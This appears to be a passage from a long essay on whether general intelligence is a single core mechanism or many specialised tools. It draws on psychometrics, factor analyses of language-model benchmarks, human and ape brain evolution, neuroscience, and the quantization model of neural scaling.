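Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed one alternative, mutualism, in 2006. On this theory, abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which gives her more practice at reasoning, and a child who reasons well can guess more words from their context. A much simplified version has two equations:

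vocabulary = V + m × reasoning

reasoning = R + m × vocabulary

V and R are the levels the child would reach if the abilities didn't interact, and m is how much each ability helps the other. If V and R are independent and vary equally across children, solving the equations gives a correlation of 2m / (1 + m²) between the finished abilities. When m is 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, even though V and R are unrelated. Thomson's model gave about the same correlation with half the abilities in each test.

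Mutualism predicts more transfer than Thomson's model does. With the same m, raising R by one point would raise vocabulary by about a quarter of a point. Someone who holds the core view would also expect a gain in reasoning to spread, but in mutualism it spreads through many links between separate abilities, and only where those links already exist.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to the core view. In this theory, each test needs several processes at once. Some, such as controlling attention and keeping a goal in mind, are needed in nearly every test, while others, such as mentally rotating shapes, are needed in only a few. Strength in one process can't fully make up for weakness in another. Someone who loses track of the question will get it wrong whether it is about words or shapes, so attention limits performance on both kinds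 of test and the scores correlate. The theory has no single general ability, but it does include a few mechanisms that serve nearly all domains, which is what the core view requires. Those mechanisms may be quite modest, however, and even excellent attention won't supply the vocabulary that a verbal test needs.

In a 2011 post after the live debate, Hanson suggested three alternatives, which were assortative mating, abilities that complement each other, and some overall resource in brain chemistry. The resource is the most interesting because it is a common cause that has nothing to do with architecture. In a house with low voltage, the lights are dim, the kettle is slow and the drill is weak. Measuring these appliances in a thousand houses with different voltages would produce a strong general factor with a single cause, even though a lamp and a drill work in different ways. Researchers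 have linked g to a particular network of brain regions, but that link could reflect either a shared resource or a shared mechanism.

All of these explanations are about differences between people. A reasoning process that is the same in everybody adds nothing to the correlations, so g is not evidence for or against it. This seriously limits Yudkowsky's use of the IQ factor in 2011, because the core he had in mind separates humans from chimpanzees.

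### One factor in the machines

Researchers can apply this method to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the mental tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) did this with 29 language models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and the core skill of modelling language, and concluded that the models' capabilities were not a single thing. Conway, of process overlap theory, was a co-author.

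Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reached a different result with a much larger sample of 591 models. Across 12 benchmarks, one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They thought the benchmarks mostly measured achievement (knowledge and practised skill) and found little sign of the ability to handle new problems, so they didn't take the factor as evidence of general intelligence. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to collections of tests that leave out too many aspects of intelligence.

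Later analyses have mostly found one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and no other factor stood out from what random data would produce. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the leading component accounted for almost 70% of the variance in a different collection, with up to three components above chance.

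Even creative abilities rise and fall together in AI models. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks in six fields, including humour, storytelling and science, and one factor captured 81.5% of the variance. On five tasks that people also did, creativity was significantly more general in the models than in the people. This may be because a human poet can spend twenty years on poems and none on engineering, while every large model has read a great deal of both.

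That makes the models look more like the product of a core mechanism than people do. But a company designs each model in a series to improve on the last, which makes the comparison with people difficult.

### Growing up, and growing larger

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Release date has the same effect among AI models. Models from 2019 are bad at almost everything and models from 2025 are good at many things, so nearly any two benchmarks will correlate in a study that includes both.

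Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that correlations between benchmarks depend partly on which models are compared. In its data, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two on coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A small gap like this would be expected under the core view, but a wide range of models could also produce it. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and a comparison that wide will put the models in nearly the same order whatever the test is about. Another covers only models released since December 2024, where rankings can differ more from one benchmark to another.

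Krakauer, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to remove the effect of time. He took 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks were still positive. In these data, release date inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it. Some inflation may remain, because progress sped up in 2024 and a straight line can't capture that.

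Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when researchers apply the methods of psychology to language models, the dominant factor they extract looks like a stand-in for model size. Kearns's own method, which lets size influence several separate capabilities, gave a more parsimonious fit to the scores than standard factor analysis and removed the dominant factor.

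In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and linked about 40% of the variance in scores to model size. They compared six structures for the models' abilities. The structure with a separate ability for each benchmark and no general factor fitted the correlations worst, and one with a general factor plus something specific to each benchmark did well. They also point out that many of the entries are altered versions of a few base models. Counting these separately is a little like running an IQ study with many identical twins.

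It isn't obvious that researchers should subtract size, though. Bigger feet don't improve a child's vocabulary, but making a network larger does improve its performance, in many subjects at once. Someone with the core view would count this as evidence for a core, since one learning method turns more computing power into more ability everywhere. Someone with the toolbox view would reply that a larger network has room for more tools. In Thomson's terms, a model with twice as many small abilities would do better on every test, even without a common mechanism.

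### Has the general factor begun to split?

To see whether the general factor has changed, Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analyzed each separately, using the four benchmarks other than graduate science.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
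| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to a time when every laboratory was training larger networks of the same type on more data. Laboratories then began to specialise, and from September 2024 they released reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer. In the last group, a second component accounts for nearly all the remaining variance, about 35%. It seems to separate models that are good at searching for a solution from models that are good at recalling one.

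The fall to 64% is weak evidence. The last group has only four models, too few for a significance test on four benchmarks, and swapping one model could change the result a great deal. Krakauer acknowledges this and calls the second component suggestive. In both groups large enough to test, he found only one significant component.

His comparison of the two middle periods is better. On all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the general factor's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that the periods are too short for release dates to explain this, and concludes that the models had really begun to diverge. But the earlier period is about twice as long as the later one, so release dates may have inflated its share more. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%. When most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences come largely from accidents,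 such as a few badly worded questions, which don't correlate across benchmarks. The general factor's share would then fall even if the models worked exactly as before.

Krakauer also claims that there are trade-offs underneath the general factor. After he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, which he takes as a sign that a gain in one ability comes with a loss in another. But removing the factor produces most of this pattern by itself. When a factor weights five benchmarks about equally, removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders must then add up to zero, so a high one on some benchmarks has to be offset by a low one on others. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The pairs that stay positively correlated may still be informative.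 They include competition mathematics with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. But these results don't show that a model has to lose knowledge to get better at programming.

### Everybody aims at the same tests

Even if date and size had no effect, two other things could make models' abilities rise together. Models learn from largely the same internet text, so they pick up a similar mixture of subjects. Laboratories also work to raise scores on all the benchmarks they know their customers and rivals will look at.

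*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by an analyst at Epoch AI, describes two possible reasons why abilities rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. A supermarket's bread, fish and cheese may similarly all get better in the same year because the owners spent money on all three, even though improving one does not improve the others. The two worlds resemble the core view and the toolbox view, and to a first approximation they produce the same benchmark scores.

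The analyst started from 39 benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variance, with positive and fairly even weights across the benchmarks. The second was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks that involve operating software over many steps, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

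This is a little evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on software work, and its models weren't exceptional at mathematics, where it had made no similar effort. The analyst calls the evidence weak. The statistics are borderline, and where models had no score on a benchmark, he filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. Two versions of Claude are likely to be similar, so some of one version's scores may have been estimated from the other's. The result also fits a world with a strong core and some specialisation on top, in which a generally capable model is still better at the work it was trained on most.

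He thinks developers' spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, may be stronger evidence. If improving one ability improved all the others, developers would have less need to buy practice for each. But he acknowledges that this depends on how far the practice generalises. A company might buy a thousand environments to improve one general skill.

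He suggests that a better test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, that no model has trained on, and see whether it correlates with the general component. In the deep world it should. In practice, outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it saw in training.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. The models' average scores on the three correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But scores on one part, a set of pattern puzzles in pictures, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Puzzles of this kind are the standard measure of people's ability to solve new problems.

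Ten models are too few to conclude much from either number. Models generally handle pictures worse than text, so the 0.09 may only reflect which laboratories had worked on vision. The 0.86 could come from a core mechanism, or from richer laboratories doing better at everything.

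## What do human brains and human evolution suggest?

Test scores can't reveal a mechanism that everybody shares, but comparing humans with chimpanzees might. The two lineages separated about six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and the two species' brains have nearly the same parts. Yet humans have spread to every continent, while chimpanzees survive in shrinking patches of African forest. If a small change in brain design had such a large effect, general intelligence may depend on something small.

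### The argument from chimpanzees

In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky argues that evolution has not had time to build much complicated new machinery since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, so whatever makes humans intelligent must be "the last layer of icing on the cake". He says chimpanzees have skills that people lack, such as drawing ants out of a nest with a stick, but are not better than people at any branch of science. He adds that a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's (most researchers say three), but four chimpanzees can't compete with one human.

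*Surprised by Brains* (2008) describes two imaginary observers arguing about early humans. The sceptic argues that because chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with these creatures, chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The other observer suspects "discontinuous returns on brain complexity" but can only guess at the reason. A single missing part might make a difference as large as that between walking and flying. Learning might compound during childhood. The human line might have started a long sequence of changes that chimpanzees had not. Only the first guess is clearly a version of the view that general intelligence is one core mechanism.

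Two animals can have nearly the same brain parts and very different abilities, so the similarity between the brains is a weaker clue than it seems. According to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, almost every structure and cell type in a mouse's brain also exists in a primate's.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes another objection, from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, because a chimpanzee's life hardly depends on them. The gap between humans and chimpanzees would then be large partly because these abilities had never been selected for in the chimpanzee line. Similarly, a school that has never taught swimming will see large gains in its first year of lessons, even if the teacher has no special method.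 Yudkowsky could reply that the human gains still took little further evolution once selection for them began, and that this needs an explanation.

We also have only one case to learn from. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises this objection, along with the question of how other pairs of animals that differ in intelligence get along. Yudkowsky admitted in the debate that he was reasoning from a single example.

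### A threshold in copying

Hanson agrees that our ancestors crossed a threshold, but he thinks it was a cultural one. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he credited language with making human culture more precise and portable, and free hands and wider ranges with giving people more use for that culture.

Some invented numbers show how such a threshold could work. Suppose a group invents ten useful tricks in each generation, and its children learn a fixed share of what the adults know. If they learn half, the group levels off at 20 tricks. If they learn 90%, it levels off at 100. Suppose also that known tricks suggest new ones, with every 100 known tricks leading to two more per generation. The total still levels off if children learn less than 98%, but above 98% it grows without limit. Children who learn 97% and children who learn 99% would be hard to tell apart in a laboratory, but the first group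 would stop at about 1,000 tricks, while the second might eventually accumulate enough to reach the Moon. This is the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's k, and the threshold requires no new mechanism for reasoning.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that human brainpower alone can't explain how people came to live in so many different places. Henrich uses the fate of European explorers as evidence. In 1845 Sir John Franklin's expedition sailed for the Canadian Arctic, and ice trapped its two ships near King William Island. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. The sailors had brains as good as those of the Inuit but didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or sew the right clothes. Disease and bad food probably contributed too, so the expedition doesn't isolate the effect of missing knowledge.

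Neanderthals' brains may have been larger than ours, as Yudkowsky noted in 2013. But according to the Edge talk *Infinite Stupidity*, their toolkit barely changed in about 300,000 years in Europe. The talk attributes the contrast with our species to a tiny genetic difference that made us better at social learning. Archaeologists have since credited Neanderthals with more invention than that, but if the contrast is even roughly right, a large brain was not enough to make their tools advance as ours did.

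Copying may itself require a good deal of intelligence, which is a difficulty for Hanson. A child can copy the way somebody holds a knife, but she can't learn algebra just by imitating the marks on the page. In an imaginary exchange in Yudkowsky's 2013 report, one side argues that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. The other side replies that nobody discovers electricity alone either, and that the more credit we give to population and writing, the less we can give to the individual brain.

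Yudkowsky was willing to believe that humans had crossed a one-time threshold in communication, but he doubted that they had got far past it, since minds that could hand over whole skills perfectly, or make thousands of copies of Einstein, would be much further past it. He also asked why printing should have brought such large gains if speech and writing had already captured most of the benefit.

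### More neurons of the same kind

Until the 2000s, neuroscientists usually said that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and was an exception among mammals. Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested this by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in a small sample. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she concluded that the human brain is a primate brain scaled up in the ordinary way, with about 86 billion neurons. Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion, about a third as many (*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, 2015).

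Adding neurons enlarges a primate brain much less than a rodent brain. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel explains that a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is ten or eleven times as large, while a rodent brain would be 35 times as large. By her estimate, a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing around 35 kilograms.

Researchers dispute the exact number of neurons in the human brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned whether anyone knows it, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the estimate of about 86 billion. Counts for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and thought, vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) reviews three sets of measurements in which individuals ranged from about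 7 billion to 32 billion. Some of that range is real variation between people, which suggests that a modest difference in neuron count doesn't determine how clever somebody is.

Comparisons between species also show that the total number of neurons doesn't determine intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, against about 16 billion in a person's. That fits the idea that intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons. Pilot whales don't fit it so well. Another team estimated in 2014 that one species has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, though that team used a different counting method.

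People often attribute human reasoning to an unusually large prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead. Older anatomical figures in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* put it at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* reports that it holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. The figures differ partly because the first set measures the area's extent and the second counts its neurons. The area's connections may matter more than its size or neuron count. Science Focus' *We’ve finally discovered how your brain differs from a chimp’s* describes a 2025 study that found more connectivity in the prefrontal area of humans than in that of chimpanzees or macaques.

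Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms account for most of the difference between human and ape intelligence. He argues that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain were enough to make a human, evolution would have done it much faster. He adds that an animal that thinks more efficiently could save energy by shrinking its brain. Human ancestors instead grew larger brains, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

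This assumes that our ancestors could always have supplied a larger brain with enough energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors may have escaped an energy limit that still constrains other apes. Herculano-Houzel has argued that cooking removed this limit by letting people get more energy from their food in less time. If food was the limit, slow growth in brain size is not evidence that evolution was slow to improve the brain's algorithms. Fessl's *Reptiles are the Real Bird Brains* reports just four large increases in the number of neurons among reptiles, birds and mammals, although these groups have been evolving for over 300 million years. This is another sign that neurons are hard to add.

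However, evolution changed more than the number. *Purkinje cells evolved to have increasingly complex architecture* (Pusdekar, 2026) compares 11 primate species. Purkinje cells carry the output of the cerebellum's cortex, and over time a growing share of them in apes and humans acquired several main branches instead of one. This may let a single cell handle more separate streams of input. The change was gradual, with no obvious jump in the human lineage.

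### Toddlers and apes

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orang-utans. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts that children and chimpanzees performed about equally on physical problems, such as keeping track of hidden objects. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching, the children were right about twice as often as the apes. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have a specialised set of social skills that develops early, and not simply more general intelligence.

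This is good evidence for Hanson, because the difference appears in the abilities he thinks started cultural growth. But the apes were taking tests from humans, while the children dealt with adults of their own species. Two-year-olds are also still developing, so a mechanism for abstract reasoning that matures at ten would not show up in this experiment.

The tests may also miss what separates apes from other animals. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and found that their results were largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens also did about as well as apes. Either extra neurons add very little ability in this range, or the tests measure skills that many social animals need and few that depend on a large brain.

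Social learning and individual intelligence may not be separate. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orang-utans, which are sociable in the wild, with their more solitary Bornean relatives. All the animals lived in zoos, so their surroundings were similar, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The researchers think that when animals have more chances to learn from others, selection favours better learning in general. If so, the cultural account gives some support to a core mechanism, because selection for the ability to copy would also have improved a general ability to learn.

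Apes raised around people have not developed the full range of human abilities, though. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to use symbols by watching researchers teach his adoptive mother. He later responded correctly to 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, while a two-year-old girl managed 66%. Within a year or two the girl was speaking in full sentences, but Kanzi stayed at roughly the level he had shown on the test for the rest of his life. Hanson argues that chimpanzees don't hold even simple jobs because most animals refuse to take orders, however clever they are. That may be true of jobs, but it doesn't explain why Kanzi stopped improving.

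### Changes in the genes

Geneticists have found some of the changes that separate humans from other apes. One gene, ARHGAP11B, arose by partial duplication of another gene after the split from chimpanzees. It increases the number of cells that go on to produce neurons. In 2020 researchers put it into marmoset fetuses, and their cortex grew larger and more folded than usual.

Other changes affect the DNA that controls when and where genes are active. About 3,000 stretches of DNA stayed almost the same through most of mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in humans. One of them, HARE5, controls a gene involved in brain growth. In a 2015 study, mouse embryos with the human version had brains about 12% larger than those with the chimpanzee version. In a 2025 study that inserted the human DNA in a more natural way, the increase was about 6.5%.

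These genes mostly increase the number of neurons or change when neurons form. Nobody has found one that produces a new way of reasoning, although researchers have tested few of the candidates in living animals, and mouse experiments can't show whether a gene helps with algebra. On present evidence, the genetic change looks like many modest adjustments to growth. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* similarly describes human brain evolution as several cycles that reinforced one another, from metabolism within the body to changes that took generations.

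This is evidence against a single dramatic genetic invention, but not against a single mechanism, because evolution could have enlarged an old mechanism step by step, much as engineers improved Hanson's locomotives.

### Is the cortex the same everywhere?

Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in 1978 that all parts of the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, do basically the same thing. On his account, visual areas process sight and auditory areas process sound because of where their input comes from and where their output goes, while the circuits in between are much the same. If he was right, one learning mechanism could underlie sight, speech and mathematics.

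Some of the best evidence came from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. In newborn ferrets, his team redirected the nerves from the eye to the part of the brain that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, arranged in maps like those in visual cortex. In 2000 the team showed that the ferrets could use this cortex to see. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and taught the animals to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

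Human brains can also put cortex to new uses. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and magnetic pulses that disrupt it make them misread the letters.

But the rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and their maps were less orderly, so the auditory cortex was not a perfect substitute. Sight and hearing also both involve finding patterns in sensory signals, so the experiments don't show that the same tissue could have learned a different kind of task, such as planning a journey. The anatomical evidence for a uniform cortex has weakened as well. A 1980 study reported about 147,000 neurons beneath every square millimetre of cortex across many mammals, but Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues later found at least a threefold variation among primates alone. This counts against the idea that the cortex consists of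 identical units, although units with different numbers of neurons could still do the same job.

A shared learning rule could produce a separate circuit for each skill, so even a perfectly uniform cortex wouldn't show that adults think with one mechanism. To find out whether they do, researchers have to look at what adult brains do during different tasks and at what people lose when part of the brain is damaged.

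### A network for hard problems

John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, noticed that the same set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes becomes active in almost any demanding task. He called it the multiple-demand network. In 2013 he, Evelina Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people during seven different tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. The same patches became more active as each task got harder, even within one person's brain. Duncan thinks these regions divide a problem into steps and keep track of what is relevant to each step.

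Scans can't show that a region is necessary, since it might be active only because people are trying harder. So Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage to limited parts of the cortex. Damage to multiple-demand regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere did not.

This is probably the best evidence from neuroscience for a core mechanism. If all cortex contributed equally to reasoning, the loss would depend only on how much tissue a patient had lost. But the network isn't enough by itself, since someone with an intact network still can't fix a car without knowing about engines. Its role is closer to coordinating the work than to doing all of it. Process overlap theory, which explains g by a few widely shared processes, predicts something like this.

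Other researchers disagree about where in the brain this coordination happens. In 2023 Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues in London tested 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain, nearly three times as many as Woolgar's team. Only those with frontal damage did worse than healthy people on a standard set of pattern puzzles, and damage on the right lowered scores more. Neither the presence nor the amount of damage to the multiple-demand network made a difference. In 2025 the same group gave 247 patients new tests of reasoning by analogy and by logic, and again linked failure to a network mostly in the right frontal lobe.

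It is hard to say which group is right, because they used different tests and different ways of mapping damage, and stroke damage doesn't follow the boundaries of brain networks. Both found that reasoning depends on some brain areas much more than others.

### Language without reasoning, and reasoning without language

The best-established division in the brain is between language and reasoning. Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, has mapped a network in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, that responds strongly when people read, listen or speak. It responds very little when they do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or listen to music. Reading computer code mainly engages a different network, the multiple-demand network, even though it resembles reading language.

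Brain damage can also impair language while leaving much of reasoning intact. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe damage to their language regions. The men could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "the lion killed the man", but they could solve subtraction problems, where the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets. Other patients with almost no language can play chess and work out what caused an event. Woolgar's group later reanalysed its patients and found that damage to the language network did not predict a loss of fluid intelligence after accounting for damage to the multiple-demand network.

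Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people don't need it to think. But these patients learned to reason while they still had language, which may have been essential for building the abilities that later survived without it. The conclusion still fits Hanson's account of human origins quite well. If language is mainly for communication, it would have mattered because it let people share what they knew.

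More selective losses are common. People with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces, sometimes including their own family's, although many can still identify cars or birds. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but his IQ was 112 when psychologists tested him two years later. He could hold a conversation and solve puzzles, but he would then forget doing so.

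Such cases rule out a version of the core view in which one mechanism does everything, but few people hold that version. Yudkowsky's core was always a set of cooperating parts, and in 2011 he compared the brain to a body with one heart instead of a hundred little ones. The cases are compatible with his view, but they are also what Minsky would have expected, so choosing between the two depends on how many systems there are. A few dozen large ones would support Yudkowsky, and thousands of small ones would support Minsky. Lesions are a poor way to count them, because a stroke usually destroys billions of neurons at once and would not reveal a specialised circuit the size of a pinhead.

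### One network or the whole brain?

Researchers also disagree about where g comes from in the brain. In a 2026 study of 831 healthy adults, Ramsey Wilcox, Aron Barbey and colleagues combined scans of resting brain activity with scans of the long fibres that connect brain regions, and looked for features that predicted each person's general score. The useful features were spread across many networks. Weak connections between distant regions were especially important, as were regions well placed to steer activity elsewhere. The team concluded that g depends on how efficiently the whole brain communicates and does not belong to any one region or network.

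This is compatible with the lesion studies, which test what reasoning requires rather than why healthy people differ in it. Removing the battery stops any car, but differences in fuel economy between working cars may have almost nothing to do with batteries. Similarly, frontal regions could be necessary for everyone's reasoning even if healthy people differ mainly in the quality of their long-distance brain connections.

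The wiring result doesn't clearly support either side of the larger dispute. Efficient communication is a general property that helps with nearly every task, as the core view requires. But it would help a large collection of specialized mechanisms at least as much as a single one, because they need to exchange more information. Correlations in studies of this kind are also modest, so most of the difference between people remains unexplained.

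### What carries over to machines

The size of the human genome limits how much design a general intelligence needs. Yudkowsky pointed out in the 2011 debate that the genome holds about 750 megabytes and that at least 90% of it is probably junk. The design for the whole body would then fit in about 75 megabytes, far less than Windows Vista. Commenters on the transcript argued about how much of the genome is junk, and one objected that DNA does nothing without a living cell to read it. But even if the true figure is several times larger, the genes do not encode a lifetime's skills.

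Seventy-five megabytes is still enough to describe a great many specialised tools, since it equals nearly two million lines of computer code at forty characters a line. So the size of the genome shows that a capable learner can have a fairly short description by the standards of modern software, but it does not show that the description is simple.

Evolution's limits don't necessarily apply to engineers. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and its brain has to run on the food its family can find, while an AI company can build a larger data centre. Evolution also had to improve brains through small changes that each helped straight away. Most importantly, Christiano objects that evolution began to favour skill at science and technology only late, whereas AI developers have been trying for years to make their systems useful for such work. If that is why the human advance was so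 sudden, machines should improve more steadily.

Hanson also saw a difference in how advantages spread. In a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, he wrote that species boundaries kept the key human innovations from reaching chimpanzees, who could not interbreed with humans or copy their brains. Within our species, ideas have spread by imitation, which has limited the lead of the people who first had them. Yudkowsky answered that people won't be able to install an AI's improved algorithms in their heads. That would leave people in the position of the chimpanzees, but rival AI developers could still copy the design.

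## Do trained neural networks contain one mechanism or many?

The genes that build a human brain contain far less information than the skills the brain ends up with. Large language models also start with far less information than their skills contain, and they are much easier to study because a researcher can change any part of one and see what happens.

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on them. The arithmetic depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, another program gives the network some text, measures how well it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this with more text. A programmer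 can write this procedure in a few hundred lines of code that contain nothing about French, chemistry or long division, but the trained network can handle all three.

Neural networks learn every subject through the same training procedure, but that procedure could still build a separate circuit for each skill, as a shared learning rule in the cortex could. We can't tell from test scores whether it does, so researchers have examined the networks' internals.

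### How many small steps make a smooth curve

Researchers measure a network's errors by its loss, which is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. Loss falls as networks get larger, following a power law. Particular abilities improve less regularly, and networks may fail at a task at every size up to some point and then succeed at larger sizes.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both patterns. They assumed that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. They also assumed that usefulness falls off as a power law, so that quantum number k helps with a fraction

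p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ

of all tokens, where ζ is the constant that makes the fractions add up to 1. If α is 1, the second quantum is useful a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often.

Suppose that the average loss on a token is b if the network lacks the quantum that the token needs, and a if it has it. A network with the n most useful quanta then has a loss of

L_n = a × (p_1 + … + p_n) + b × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

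Because all the fractions add up to 1, this equals

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that need something the network hasn't learned. An integral gives a good approximation to it, and the result is

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α × ζ)

So the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of the number of quanta. With α at 1, about 6% of tokens still need a quantum the network hasn't learned after it has learned ten, and 0.6% after it has learned a hundred. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, the avoidable loss also falls as a power of the network's size, with the same exponent. The exponent for the amount of training data is smaller, α / (α + 1), because a network needs some minimum number of examples of each quantum and rare quanta seldom come up.

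Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem to check that a network's average loss can fall smoothly even when it learns separate skills suddenly. In each of the problem's 500 tasks, the network saw a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to say whether three particular positions held an odd number of ones. Every task used its own three positions, and some tasks came up much more often than others. The network learned each task rather suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell smoothly. Because the researchers had built the separate skills into the data, this shows only that the explanation could be right.

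The results were less clear on real text. Michaud and colleagues tested seven Pythia models, a family of open language models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers). Across the six smaller models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, which means that halving it would take about 4,000 times as many parameters. The largest model didn't fit the curve. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one size, as the theory predicts, but on most it improved at several sizes. This may be because most tokens depend on several quanta, as Michaud and colleagues suggest, but we would also see gradual improvement if there were no discrete skills.

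*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. The model also fails in the simplest case, where usefulness falls off as 1/k, as word frequencies roughly do. There α is zero, so the formula predicts no power-law improvement with size, but real networks do improve. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives power laws from a different assumption, about how hard it is for a network to move from one internal method to another. A smooth curve therefore can't show that a network is made of separate skills.

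Even if the theory is right, it supports the toolbox view less than it appears to. Michaud and colleagues count both a single stored fact and a whole algorithm as a quantum. A general method of reasoning could therefore be a single quantum, useful for predicting a great many tokens and so among the first that a network would learn.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

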